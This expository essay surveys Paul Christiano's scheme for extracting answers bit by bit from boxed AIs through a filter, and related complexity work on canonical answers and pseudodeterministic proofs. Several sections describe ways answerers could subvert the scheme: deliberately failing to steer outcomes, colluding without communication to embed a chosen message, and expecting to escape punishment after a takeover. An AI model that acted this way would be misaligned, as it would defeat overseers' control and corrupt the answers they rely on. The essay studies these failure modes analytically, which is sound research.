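The AI sends its answer to the filter described earlier, which reports only whether the answer passed. The report always comes after a fixed time, say ten minutes. The user then releases the AI if it succeeded and destroys it if it failed. The next question goes to a new AI.

To get a proof of a theorem, the user asks for a proof that is one bit long, then one that is two bits long, and so on until an AI succeeds, perhaps at ten million bits. Then the user asks for a proof of that length that starts with 0. If the AI fails, the first bit must be 1. The user settles each later bit the same way and ends up with a complete proof without seeing anything an AI wrote. It is the shortest proof the AIs could find and, among those of the same length, the first in dictionary order.

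The conference timetable doesn't require a search for the length, because every timetable has six bits if 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for slots 1 to 4. For example, "A1 B2 C3" is 000110.

| Is there a valid timetable that starts with... | Meaning | Filter's report | Bits settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A in slot 1 or 2 | yes | 0 |
| 00 | A in slot 1 | yes | 00 |
| 000 | A in slot 1, B in slot 1 or 2 | yes | 000 |
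| 0000 | A and B both in slot 1 | no | 0001 |
| 00010 | A in slot 1, B in slot 2, C in slot 1 or 2 | no | 00011 |
| 000110 | A in slot 1, B in slot 2, C in slot 3 | yes | 000110 |

An answerer that wants C in slot 4 can submit "A1 B2 C4" in answer to each of the first three questions. It will pass each time, but the organiser sees only "yes". On the last question, only "A1 B2 C3" passes.

Christiano claimed the AI had "exactly zero influence" over the result, in a strong sense that he found hard to formalise. He didn't claim the result would be safe. If almost all cancer cures also wiped out humanity, the first one in dictionary order probably would too.

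The procedure is slow. A proof of ten million bits takes about 20 million questions, half of them to find its length. At ten minutes per question, that is about 380 years. Christiano also sketched a faster variant that uses random constraints and needs about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion.

Some commenters doubted the filter. RolfAndreassen asked how people could build one that a much smarter AI couldn't manipulate, and jimrandomh replied that proof checkers are very simple programs. Another commenter, ewbrownv, thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out a secure checker. The commenter Perplexed explained that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs, while a checker only has to examine an existing proof.

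### What a false "no" can do

The filter reports "yes" only after it has received a valid answer, so no AI can produce a false "yes". But any AI can fail on purpose. If the sixth answerer submits nothing, the organiser concludes that the last bit is 1 and gets 000111, which is "A1 B2 C4", so this one refusal moves C to the end of the afternoon.

The six answerers together can produce any of the 24 valid timetables by refusing at the right points, so as a group they still have all 4.58 bits of discretion. The last timetable in dictionary order, "A4 B3 C2", takes four refusals. A commenter called apophenia made the general point that an AI can prove a "yes" to such questions, but nobody knows a general way to prove a "no", so the AI can send bits of its choice by failing on purpose.

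Christiano relied on rewards to prevent this. Each AI has to care more about its own release than about anything it could achieve by refusing. In his more realistic version, the AI's only goal is that someone presses a reward button before anyone presses a punishment button. He thought such an AI would be much easier to build than one that shares human values.

Vladimir_Nesov, another commenter, asked why the user of such an AI needs the procedure and can't just ask for the shortest proof the AI can find. Christiano answered that rewarding honest replies requires recognising dishonest ones, whereas in his procedure the user only has to reward success.

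The user also has to punish failures the AI couldn't avoid. In the timetable example, the fourth and fifth answerers fail whatever they do. The commenter Jack worried that AIs with impossible tasks might go on strike. Christiano replied that these AIs have no influence anyway, because the filter returns "no" whatever they submit.

### Would the answerers cooperate?

Yudkowsky objected that AIs in separate boxes could cooperate without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the others would do. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jsteinhardt described a target they might all choose, "the lexicographically first proof that contains some pernicious message to humanity". For the conference, the target could be the first valid timetable with C in slot 4. Each answerer can work out alone that this is "A1 B2 C4", and only the sixth has to refuse. According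 to nshepperd, even AIs with different aims might cooperate by choosing an answer that tricks people into freeing an AI that would give each of them a little of what it wants.

Christiano replied that an AI that refuses suffers the worst possible outcome and gains nothing from what the others achieve later. jimrandomh agreed that this follows if the AI puts avoiding punishment strictly before everything else, but thought a real AI was very unlikely to have such preferences. For example, it might expect to undo its punishment after taking over the world.

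Christiano argued that a refusing AI has nothing left to gain, but later added a note that this resembled an argument he rejected, the one for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, one box holds a thousand dollars, and a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a second, closed box only if it expected you to take the closed box alone. The money is already in place when you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one. But people who reason this way nearly always find the closed box empty.

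In April 2012, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also works on decision theory, asked Christiano whether he still believed in the scheme in light of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In that post, Wei Dai imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. Because the millionth digit of pi is odd, the paperclip AI controls a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, the staple AI would have controlled one that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before either AI had calculated the digit, both would have gained by agreeing to swap control. The staple AI now asks the paperclip AI to act as if they had agreed.

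Wei Dai didn't settle whether the paperclip AI should hand over control. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason why an AI might. If an AI has to fix its decision procedure before it can calculate the digit, it would probably choose one that keeps to such a deal later, even after seeing proof that it has lost.

The same reasoning can apply to answerers that care only about their own release. Suppose the only valid answers are 0111 and 1000. If every answerer does its best, the reports are yes, no, no, no, and the user destroys three of the four answerers. If the first answerer refuses, the reports are no, yes, yes, yes, and the user destroys only the first. Before the answerers know which answers are valid or which question each will get, they would all agree to refuse in cases like this, because it lowers each one's risk of being destroyed from three in four to one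 in four. Once the first answerer has found 0111, it would do better to break the agreement. If it still acts as it would have agreed to, it refuses, and the user gets 1000, which isn't the first valid answer.

Christiano told Wei Dai that the scheme doesn't work, and added this to his post. He also thought he hadn't stated the problem precisely enough. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, he later helped develop ideas for solving a variant of Wei Dai's problem. But even if an ideal agent shouldn't keep such agreements, a user of the scheme would need to know that these particular AIs won't keep them.

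jsteinhardt had suggested two remedies, which were to give the AIs conflicting aims or to ask only questions with a unique answer. With a unique answer, however, the user wouldn't need the procedure in the first place.

### The first answer an AI can find

Christiano's procedure gives the first answer that the AIs find, which may not be the first that exists, even if every AI does its best. He changed the wording of his questions from "is there" to "can you find" after the commenter Oscar_Cunningham pointed out the difference.

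For three talks this makes no difference. With several hundred talks, an AI might honestly fail to find a timetable with the first talk in slot 1, although one exists, and the next AI would then search among timetables with that talk in slot 2. A more capable AI would have produced a different result, so the result depends on how the AIs search, and therefore on how their developers trained them. If their method happens to miss timetables that are good for C, C's speaker loses out without any AI refusing. The organiser can't distinguish this from a deliberate refusal, although anyone who finds an earlier valid timetable can show that something went wrong.

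### Finding the first answer and confirming it

With a trustworthy device that could answer any yes/no question in NP, the organiser could find the first valid timetable by asking one question per bit. Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with such a device form the class FP^NP. In 1988, Mark Krentel proved that finding the first satisfying assignment, meaning the first list of values that makes a logical formula true, is complete for this class. This means that every other problem in the class can be turned into this one, including finding the length of the shortest route through a set of cities.

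Without the device, the "no" answers are the hard ones to confirm. To confirm that 000110 comes first, the organiser must know that no valid timetable starts with 0000 and that none starts with 00010. Each 1 in the answer requires one such claim, and together these claims are equivalent to the coNP statement that no earlier valid answer exists.

In general, a short proof that an answer is the first valid one is unlikely to exist. Suppose the organiser adds the answer "cancel the conference", which is always valid and comes last in the order. It is then the first valid answer only if no timetable works. If there were always a short proof that an answer is the first valid one, there would also be a short proof whenever a set of talks has no valid timetable, and NP would equal coNP.

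### Would another rule be easier to check?

Dictionary order is only one way to single out an answer. In 1996, Lane Hemaspaandra, Ashish Naik, Mitsunori Ogihara and Alan Selman proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, no rule can, for all problems in NP, pick one valid answer to every question and supply short evidence that it is the right one.

Hemaspaandra (2014), in *Beautiful Structures*, explains why the obvious approach fails. A huge number of clerks could each check one timetable and keep it if it is valid, and together they would find all the valid ones. But to keep only the first, each clerk would have to know whether a colleague holds an earlier one, and the clerks can't communicate.

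That doesn't rule out a less obvious approach. *The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2006) sketches a proof that does. The proof starts by assuming that a suitable rule exists. Here, a conference is solvable if it has a valid timetable.

1. Take any two conferences and ask for one that is solvable, with a timetable as evidence. If both are, the question has two valid answers, and the rule singles out one of them as the winner. If only one is solvable, it wins. If neither is, there is no winner.
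2. Compare all solvable conferences whose descriptions have the same length, two at a time. On average a conference loses half its comparisons, so at least one loses to half or more of the others. Put it on a list, remove it and everything that beat it, and repeat with the rest. Each round removes at least half of what remains, so a list for 1,000 conferences has at most nine entries.
3. Compare a new conference of that length with every conference on the list. If it is solvable, it is either on the list or beats something on it. If it isn't solvable, it beats nothing, because everything on the list is solvable. The evidence that it lost every comparison therefore shows that it has no valid timetable.
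4. Someone might supply a false list. If a conference on it were unsolvable, and the new one were too, that comparison would have no winner and the test would stall. So the list must include a valid timetable for each conference on it. A list might still omit conferences that it needs, which could lead to a wrong verdict, but every comparison now has exactly one winner, and the rest of the proof needs no more than that.

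People with the right list for each length would therefore have short proofs that no timetable exists. This does not imply NP = coNP, because they may have no quick way to tell whether a list is complete. But earlier theorems imply that if such lists exist for all of NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Roughly, "there is a list that is right for every conference" uses only two alternating quantifiers, and with such a list, questions from higher levels need no more than two.

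Later work made the consequence more drastic, which makes the assumed rule less plausible. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Open Questions in the Theory of Semifeasible Computation*, recount that the 1996 paper already obtained a collapse to ZPP^NP, a class inside the second level. In 2005, Cai and colleagues lowered the collapse to S₂^(NP∩coNP), a class inside ZPP^NP.

The proof uses only questions with at most two valid answers, so even removing the answerer's last bit of discretion would cause the collapse. Leaving it a few bits wouldn't necessarily prevent one. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra report that the hierarchy also collapses to its second level if a rule can always cut the number of valid answers from at most three to at most two, or from any number to at most √n, where n is the length of the question. For a question of 10,000 bits, √n is 100 answers, or about 6.6 bits of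 discretion. According to Hemaspaandra, it was still not known in 2014 whether cutting three answers to two has consequences as drastic as cutting two to one.

Some reductions do work. A checker can demand two different valid timetables and use the one later in the order, which rules out the first timetable. This leaves the answerer 23 of the 24 timetables to choose from, but if only one were valid, it couldn't answer at all. If the organiser already knows that exactly 24 timetables are valid, the checker can demand all 24 and use the first. For several hundred talks, the organiser wouldn't know how many timetables are valid, and the list would usually be far too long.

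The theorem concerns a single rule for all of NP and written evidence. Some problems, such as factoring, have unique witnesses anyway. The theorem also leaves open what a checker could achieve by asking questions or using random numbers.

### First solutions in chip design

Chip designers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to find the solution to a logical formula that comes first in a fixed order. *Fast Generation of Lexicographic Satisfiable Assignments* (Petkovska, Mishchenko and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a formula with five solutions, 0001, 0101, 1010, 1011 and 1101. An ordinary solver may return any of these. A method called LEXSAT always returns 0001, the first in numerical order, so the result depends only on the logical function and the order of the variables, not on which solver the designers use or how they write the formula.

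LEXSAT works much like Christiano's procedure, except that the program can read each solution the solver finds. Suppose the program requests a solution that starts with 000 and the solver returns 000010. This shows that the fourth bit can also be 0, so the program doesn't have to test it separately. Petkovska and colleagues save more time by testing several bits at once. On average, their method was 2.4 times as fast as the best earlier one at finding the first solution, and 6.3 times as fast at listing consecutive solutions in order.

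These figures compare two ways of finding first solutions, so they don't show how much harder it is to find a first solution than an arbitrary one. *Canonical Computation without Canonical Representation* (Mishchenko, Brayton and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of solver runs each requires. An arbitrary solution takes one run. Finding the first solution the simple way takes one run per variable and is often much slower. With a more efficient method, the number of runs grows with the number of 1s in the solution or the logarithm of the number of variables, whichever is larger. For 1,000 variables, the simple method takes 1,000 runs, while the efficient one takes on the order of ten if the solution is almost all 0s and hundreds if it has hundreds of 1s.

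Petkovska and colleagues report that earlier researchers had built the search for the first solution into the solver itself, instead of running the solver repeatedly. This was faster, but it ran out of time on some difficult formulas that repeated runs could solve. They also mention that LEXSAT helped extend a heuristic for classifying logic functions from 16 inputs to as many as 194. In *SAT-Based Techniques for Lexicographically Smallest Finite Models*, Janota, Chow and colleagues use SAT solvers to put mathematical structures into a standard form by reordering their elements.

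The order of the variables can also express a preference. One industrial tool that repairs chip layouts puts the most serious rule violations first, so it fixes those before lesser ones. An organiser could start every timetable with a bit that is 1 if C is in slot 4 and 0 otherwise. The first valid timetable would then keep C out of slot 4 whenever possible.

In all these uses, people trust the solver when it reports that no solution exists. An organiser with a trusted solver can let an untrusted AI suggest a timetable, then test whether it is the first valid one in the fixed order. The test needs one run of the solver for each 1 in the answer, so 000110 needs two. For some problems this is impractical, because a single run can take longer than anyone is prepared to wait.

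### Why nobody can show that a proof is the shortest

Oscar_Cunningham suggested a way to get a mathematical proof from a single AI. The AI would submit the proof together with a second proof that no shorter one exists, and the filter would check both but print only the first. Rewards would then matter much less, because an AI that failed on purpose could only withhold the proof, not change it. (If several proofs were equally short, the second proof would also have to show that the submitted one came first.)

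Christiano doubted that an AI could do this. He expected that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but not that they could prove they had found the shortest proof. The commenter Jonathan_Graehl pointed out that one can in principle check every shorter string, since there are finitely many, but he considered this completely impractical beyond about 2^70 strings. There are already about that many strings shorter than 70 bits, which is the length of about nine characters of ordinary text.

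There is probably no general shortcut, for the same reason as with timetables. Deciding whether a statement has a proof shorter than a given length is as hard as any problem in NP, so if short proofs of minimality always existed, NP would equal coNP. Some individual theorems may still have a short proof of minimality, but Christiano thought the Riemann hypothesis probably had none short enough to check, however clever the AI.

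A known proof gives little idea of how short the shortest one is. Sernau, for example, rewrote Alpöge's Lean proof and made it much shorter. Failing to find a proof shorter than Sernau's wouldn't show that none exists.

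## Can an answerer prove that its answer is the canonical one?

An answer is canonical if it is the one valid answer that a rule fixed in advance singles out. Written evidence probably can't prove this for every problem in NP. A checker that asks questions and uses random numbers can sometimes confirm more than a checker that only reads, as in the test that shows two networks aren't isomorphic. In 2017, Goldwasser and colleagues applied such tests to canonical answers, building on earlier work about algorithms that people run themselves.

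### Random numbers, but the same answer

A randomised algorithm may return a different valid answer each time it runs. In 2011, Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser defined a kind that, for every question x with a valid answer, returns the same canonical answer s(x) with a probability of at least 2/3. Researchers now call such algorithms pseudodeterministic.

A threshold of 2/3 is enough for near certainty, because someone can run the algorithm 300 times and keep the most common answer. The chance that this answer isn't s(x) is below one in ten million. An ordinary randomised algorithm may give 300 different answers in 300 runs. Watson (2026), in *Pseudodeterminism and MA ≠ NP^BPP in Communication Complexity*, points out that repetition doesn't generally help such an algorithm in this way unless people can check its answers efficiently.

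Gat and Goldwasser's method for formulas shows how an algorithm can use random numbers and still return a fixed answer. Suppose someone needs values of x and y for which the formula xy − y isn't zero. Random values nearly always work, but they differ from run to run. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2020) describes the alternative. The algorithm first tests whether the formula is zero everywhere when x = 0. It isn't, because −y remains, so the algorithm sets x = 0. With y = 0 the result is zero, so it tries y = 1 and returns (0, 1). The algorithm uses random numbers only to test whether a formula is zero everywhere, and that question has one correct answer.

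### What a dishonest answerer can still do

Goldwasser and colleagues extended the definition to exchanges between a checker and an untrusted answerer. A pseudodeterministic proof has to meet these conditions:

- If x has a valid answer, an honest answerer can make the checker output s(x) with a probability of at least 2/3.
- Whatever a dishonest answerer does, the checker outputs either s(x) or nothing with a probability of at least 2/3.
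- If x has no valid answer, the checker outputs nothing with a probability of at least 2/3, again whatever the answerer does.

Repetition makes errors as rare as the checker wants, so the answerer can choose only whether to answer or refuse. In Christiano's procedure, a refusal made the organiser believe a false "no", which could move a talk to the end of the afternoon. Here a refusal leaves the organiser without a timetable, but it can't lead to a different timetable.

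The definition allows only one answer, but the answerer can still choose among different messages, unlike in the unambiguous proofs described earlier. Anyone who wants to limit the answerer's influence should therefore pass on the answer and discard the rest of the exchange.

### Matching two networks

The paper's main example is finding an isomorphism, a relabelling that turns one network into another. Suppose the organiser wants to reuse last year's timetable. Last year's talks were W, X, Y and Z, and the pairs that shared listeners were W–X, X–Y and Y–Z. This year's talks are A, B, C and D, and the pairs are A–B, A–D and C–D. If the organiser can match this year's talks to last year's so that the pairs correspond, each new talk can take the slot of the old talk it matches.

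There are two ways to do this. Either B, A, D and C replace W, X, Y and Z in that order, or C, D, A and B do. If W had the worst slot, an answerer that is free to choose can give that slot to B or C. The rule here is to use the first matching in alphabetical order, which is BADC.

The answerer sends BADC and then has to show that no earlier choice was possible. One of its claims is that no matching replaces W with A. The checker uses the relabelling test described above, but puts W (last year) or A (this year) first and shuffles only the other three talks. The answerer can tell which year the network came from because W shares listeners with one other talk and A with two.

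The other claim is that, once B and A have replaced W and X, C can't replace Y. The checker tests this in the same way, with the first two talks held in place. With 300 talks, there are at most 44,850 such claims. The answerer sends the whole matching first, and the checker then tests all the claims at once, so the number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of talks.

If the answerer sends a matching other than the first, an earlier choice was possible at the talk where the two matchings first differ, so at least one of the answerer's claims is false. If the checker repeats each test, the answerer is very unlikely to pass by guessing.

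Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version in which the checker does the last step itself. The answerer helps it find every symmetry of one network, meaning every relabelling that leaves the network unchanged. The checker then uses these symmetries to convert any valid matching into the first one. Here the only symmetry reverses the order of the talks, which turns CDAB into BADC, so the checker ends up with BADC whichever matching the answerer sent.

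In either version, the answerer only needs to be able to tell whether networks are isomorphic. László Babai's algorithm does this in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

### Why several hundred talks are harder

Deciding whether a valid timetable exists for several hundred talks is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if any NP-complete problem had a pseudodeterministic proof with a constant number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. This holds for any rule that singles out one valid timetable, not just dictionary order.

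The proof replaces the checker's random numbers with a fixed list. There are 2^1000 questions that are 1,000 bits long. By repeating the exchange, the checker can reduce the chance of an error on each question below 2^−1001. The chance of an error on at least one of them is then below one half, so some list of random numbers works for all of them. A checker that already has this list needs no surprise questions, and the answerer can put everything into one message. The rest of the argument is close to the one for written evidence in the previous section.

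This result does not apply to longer exchanges, in which the answerer can use the sum-check protocol to prove that the number of earlier valid timetables is zero. The number of rounds grows as a fixed power of the length of the question, which the checker can manage.

The answerer's task is much harder. The theorem assumes an answerer that can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. An AI that is good at finding timetables may be unable to prove that its timetable is the canonical one, and would then have to refuse questions it could have answered with a valid timetable.

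### Parameters with a trapdoor

Goemans and colleagues studied problems where the answerer takes polynomial time and the checker takes less time than it would need to find any solution alone. One of their reasons comes from cryptography, where many users may share parameters such as a prime p and a generator g, a number whose powers leave every possible remainder except zero when divided by p. A central authority can choose and publish both, but it might pick a pair for which it knows a trapdoor, secret information that lets it break the encryption. A proof that the pair is canonical would show that the authority "had no choice in which parameter to broadcast".

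Otherwise, the authority has about 2,036 bits of discretion when it picks a prime with exactly 2,048 binary digits, because there are about 2^2036 such primes.

Neither paper supplies a proof for such a pair, but users can agree on a starting number and take the first prime after it. Primes of this size are about 1,400 apart on average, so a computer can test the candidates in order. The smallest generator is also easy to find for anyone who knows the prime factors of p − 1. For p = 23, these are 2 and 11, and g is a generator if neither g^2 nor g^11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 fail because their 11th powers leave remainder 1, and 5 passes. An untrusted answerer could supply the factors, because only one list is correct.

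This practice lacks a full proof, because nobody has shown that the next prime is always close enough. In 2017, the best proven consistent method took subexponential time and was guaranteed to work for infinitely many lengths, but not all. In 2023, Lijie Chen and colleagues reduced the time to polynomial, again only for infinitely many lengths.

### Linear programs

A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose the organiser has 100 volunteer hours to split between two workshops. Each can use up to 80 hours, and every hour is equally useful. The best total is 100, and any split that gives the first workshop between 20 and 80 hours achieves it. An answerer could therefore give either workshop four times as much help as the other.

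Goemans and colleagues single out the lexicographically greatest solution, which makes the first quantity as large as possible, then the second, and so on. Their perturbation, like the one described earlier, adds a small number ε to the value of each unit of the first quantity, ε² to that of the second, and so on. With ε = 0.01, an hour counts as 1.01 in the first workshop and 1.0001 in the second. The only best split is then 80 hours in the first workshop and 20 in the second, with a value of 100.802.

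To prove this, the answerer sends a multiplier for each limit: 1.0001 for the limit of 100 hours in total, 0.0099 for the first workshop's limit of 80, and zero for the second's. Multiplying each limit by its multiplier and adding the results gives 100.01 + 0.792 = 100.802. For each hour, the multipliers add up to exactly what the hour is worth, 1.01 in the first workshop and 1.0001 in the second, so no split can be worth more than 100.802. If the answerer submits 20 and 80 instead, that split is worth only 100.208, and no multipliers can prove that it is the best.

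Such multipliers exist for every linear program that has a best solution, a fact called strong duality. With d variables and d limits, the check takes about d² operations, because the checker only has to multiply a d × d table of numbers by each of two lists.

Goemans and colleagues compared this with a solving time of about d^2.37, based on the fastest way then known to multiply matrices. That figure is out of date. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is exactly 9/4. The upper bound came first, and according to *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), Pass and Shpilka have since given explicit algorithms with exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes.

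The solver that Goemans and colleagues cite, by Cohen, Lee and Song, takes about d^ω + d^(2.5 − α/2) + d^(2 + 1/6) operations. Here α is the largest value for which one can multiply a d × d^α matrix by a d^α × d matrix in about d² operations. Uznański (2026) proves in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* that α is at least 1/2. The second term is therefore at most d^2.25, which equals the first, and the third is only about d^2.17, so solving now takes about d^2.25 operations. Ignoring constants, the checker's advantage for a million variables falls from a factor of about 170 to about 32. Maier notes that the new exponent doesn't change practical computing, so real solvers are no faster.

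The count of d² operations also leaves out the time it takes to calculate with numbers millions of digits long. Goemans and colleagues set ε to 2^(−3L−2), where L is at least the number of variables plus the number of limits. With 1,000 of each, the last variable's addition is below 2^(−6,000,000). They argue that the solver can work with much less precision than this suggests, but two solutions that differ only in the last two variables can differ in value by hardly more than that addition. The check may therefore save much less than d² suggests.

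### Three numbers that sum to zero

The 3-SUM problem is to find three numbers that sum to zero, one from each of three lists. It arises in geometry programs that test whether any three points lie on a line. For lists of n numbers, the fastest methods known in 2020 took about n² steps.

The canonical solution is the triple that comes first in the lists. The answerer sends it with proofs that no solution uses an earlier number from the first list, that none combines the same first number with an earlier second number, and that none combines the same first two numbers with an earlier third. Each proof must show that certain lists contain no solution.

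The lists (1, 3), (4, 6) and (−6, −8) have no solution, meaning that no triple with one number from each list sums to zero. To prove this, the answerer picks a prime, say 3, and lists every triple whose sum is a multiple of 3. There are two: 1 + 4 − 8 = −3 and 3 + 6 − 6 = 3. The checker counts these triples by tallying remainders, without going through all eight combinations. It also gets two, so the list is complete. Zero is a multiple of 3, so any solution would be on the list. Neither triple sums to zero, so there is no solution.

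For long lists, the answerer needs a prime that produces few false alarms. A nonzero sum has only a few prime factors, so most of the first n^1.5 primes produce at most about n^1.5 false alarms, up to logarithmic factors. The checker can count and test these in about n^1.5 steps. With lists of a million numbers, the answerer can choose from around 500 million suitable primes, which gives it about 29 bits of discretion over the proof, although it has none over the triple.

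The same method works whenever people can build an answer from a few parts and can quickly confirm that no solution has an earlier part. For example, suppose the organiser wants the first committee on a list that has a member from every department. The answerer can prove that its choice is the first by naming, for each earlier committee, a department with no member on it. Computer scientists call the problem of finding such a committee the hitting set problem.

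| Problem | Steps to solve | Steps to check the canonical answer | Ratio at size one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program with d variables and limits | d^2.25 | d² | 32 |
| 3-SUM with lists of n numbers | n² | n^1.5 | 1,000 |
| Three links in a network of n points that form a triangle and have weights summing to zero | n³ | n^2.75 | 32 |
| Hitting set with m entries in total | m² | m | 1,000,000 |

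The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The solving times are as of 2020, except in the first row. The checking time for triangles is n^(2 + ω/3) in the paper. The new value of ω lowers it from about n^2.79 to n^2.75.

### Is an answerer still useful?

Any demand for a canonical answer faces a dilemma. If a fast public algorithm finds the canonical answer, people can run it themselves and don't need the answerer. If nobody can prove that an answer is canonical, the demand can't be enforced, because the checker can't tell the canonical answer from any other valid one.

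Linear programs and 3-SUM are close to the first case. People can solve both on their own, so an answerer only saves them time. That still helps someone with a small computer who distrusts the owner of a large one. The timetable for several hundred talks is close to the second case, since proving that an answer is the canonical one may take more work than any AI can do.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that short written evidence can establish a canonical answer if and only if a polynomial-time algorithm can build the answer from yes/no questions for which both "yes" and "no" have short witnesses. If the proof can use a constant number of rounds of interaction, the witnesses can be short interactive proofs instead. Factoring meets the first condition, although no fast public method for it is known. Matching networks meets the second because of the interactive test.

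It is unclear how many other useful problems allow such a proof. In 2017, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an answerer can prove that a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no party gains by changing only its own plan, is the canonical one. A game can have several equilibria that favour different parties, so an answerer that picks one may decide who benefits. Goldwasser and colleagues also asked about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

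People can also write a slow program that returns the canonical answer and have the answerer prove that it ran the program correctly. *How to Avoid Debate* develops proofs of this kind for AI safety, in which a single AI runs a program that may consult human judgement or the web. One of its protocols requires that the program's output stay the same if a small fraction of the consultations go wrong. A rule such as "use the first plan that most reviewers approve" can fail this condition when a vote is close. The AI must also have time to run the program, so the method uses the AI's computing power but not any special insight it may have.

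### When consistency costs more

Even when the answerer is honest, giving the same valid answer each time can take more computing resources than giving any valid answer. The difference is sometimes small, as with minimum cuts. A minimum cut is a set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two, and *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (Agarwala and Varma, 2025) shows how to single one out.

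The idea is easiest to see when the cut must separate two given points, s and t. In the chain s–u–t with two links of equal weight, removing either one works. Agarwala and Varma add a link of tiny weight from s to every other point. Cutting s–u now also cuts the tiny links to u and to t, while cutting u–t cuts only the tiny link to t, so cutting u–t is lighter. Adding these links leaves exactly one lightest cut in any network, because if there were two, combining the points on s's side of each would give a third cut that is lighter than both. An untrusted answerer could prove that its cut is the lightest by showing a flow from s to t equal to the cut's weight.

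When s and t aren't given, the method takes only about log n × log log n times as long as a randomised algorithm, so it is still faster than the best algorithm that uses no random numbers.

Finding the same valid answer every time can be much harder than finding any valid answer. Suppose at least half of an association's million members would help at the conference, and the organiser needs one helper. Calling members at random takes at most two calls on average. Hugo Aaronson, Gur and Li (2026), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms*, recount an earlier proof that reaching the same helper each time takes at least about √N calls for N members, or on the order of 1,000 here. The bound applies even to quantum computers, which can match it. An answerer could name the first willing member on the list, but to check this the organiser would have to call everyone before that member.

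They also construct a task with the largest possible gap. A long file of ones and zeros is split into 20 blocks, each containing an odd or even number of ones. The task is to name any sequence of 20 odds and evens except the correct one. A random guess succeeds with probability 1 − 2^−20 without reading the file. An algorithm that always names the same sequence for a given file must learn something about the blocks to be sure of avoiding the correct one. Because changing a single digit switches a block between odd and even, even a quantum computer must read a sizeable share of the file to do this.

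In that task, checking an answer is also hard. When answers are easy to check, a quantum computer can always become consistent using at most about √N times the computation needed to find and check an ordinary answer.

Göös, Harms and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity*, study the task of telling few from many. Suppose the organiser wants to know whether at least 600 of 900 members want a dinner or at most 300 do, and would accept either answer for numbers in between. If the organiser calls one random member and adopts that member's preference, the answer is right with probability at least 2/3.

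A consistent answer takes far more calls. Of all the groups whose consistent answer is "few", take one with the most members who want the dinner. More than 300 of its members don't want it, and if any one of them changed their mind, the answer would have to become "many". The algorithm therefore has to call each of them with probability at least 1/3, so it makes more than 100 calls on average.

The gap persists when two parties each hold part of the data and must exchange messages. For a version of this task, Göös and colleagues prove that an ordinary randomised exchange needs about log n bits, while a consistent one needs at least some fixed power of n. Watson finds a similar gap for a task in which the ordinary exchange may give no answer but never gives a wrong one.

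### Estimates near a rounding boundary

Rounding can't make estimates completely consistent. Suppose an algorithm uses a fixed number of random draws to estimate what share of people want a dinner, then rounds to the nearest 10%. As the true share rises, the probability of each output changes gradually. But the canonical output has to change somewhere, say from 40% to 50%. The algorithm would have to return "40%" with a probability of at least 2/3 just below that point and at most 1/3 just above it, which is impossible if the probability changes gradually.

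No rounding rule avoids this, because the argument requires only that the output change somewhere. Allowing two canonical values is enough, because with enough draws the estimate is accurate enough to round to one of at most two neighbouring values.

An answerer can exploit any choice that the check leaves open. If the checker's own survey can confirm a reported share only to within one percentage point, an answerer that reports tenths of a point has 4.4 bits of discretion, as in the earlier example of inexact probabilities. If the checker rounds the report to the nearest 10%, the answerer usually has no choice left. But when the true share is within one point of a rounding boundary, such as 45%, the answerer can still choose whether its report rounds to 40% or 50%, which is one bit. A fifth of possible shares are that close to a boundary.

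## Can the checker add random constraints until one answer is left?

Random constraints can reduce the answerer's choice without requiring a proof that its answer is the canonical one. The organiser states the problem, picks some extra conditions at random, and accepts only a valid timetable that also meets them. With enough conditions, few valid timetables remain, perhaps only one, and the random draw determines which.

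### Random weights

In 1987, Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani proved the isolation lemma, which shows that small random weights can single out one valid answer with high probability. Three talks and four slots make 12 talk-slot pairs. Suppose the organiser gives each pair a random whole number from 1 to 1,200 as its weight and asks for the valid timetable with the lowest total. The probability that only one valid timetable has the lowest total is at least 99%. In general, with n elements and random whole-number weights from 1 to N, the valid set with the lowest total weight is unique with a probability of at least 1 − n/N, whichever sets are valid.

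The proof treats one pair at a time, for example "C in slot 4". Suppose every other weight has already been drawn. Let a be the total weight of the lightest valid timetable without this pair, and let b be the total weight of the lightest one with it, leaving out the pair's own weight w. The two timetables tie only if a = b + w, so at most one value of w produces a tie, and w takes that value with probability at most 1/N. The probability of such a tie for at least one of the n pairs is therefore at most n/N. If two timetables tie for lightest overall, one contains a pair that the other lacks, and a = b + w for that pair. So if no pair satisfies this equation, the lightest timetable is unique.

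The lemma works even when many timetables have the same total. With 300 talks and 40 slots, there are 12,000 talk-slot pairs and up to 10^480 timetables. Weights up to 1.2 million allow at most 360 million different totals, so enormous numbers of timetables may share a total, but there is still at least a 99% chance that only one timetable has the lowest total.

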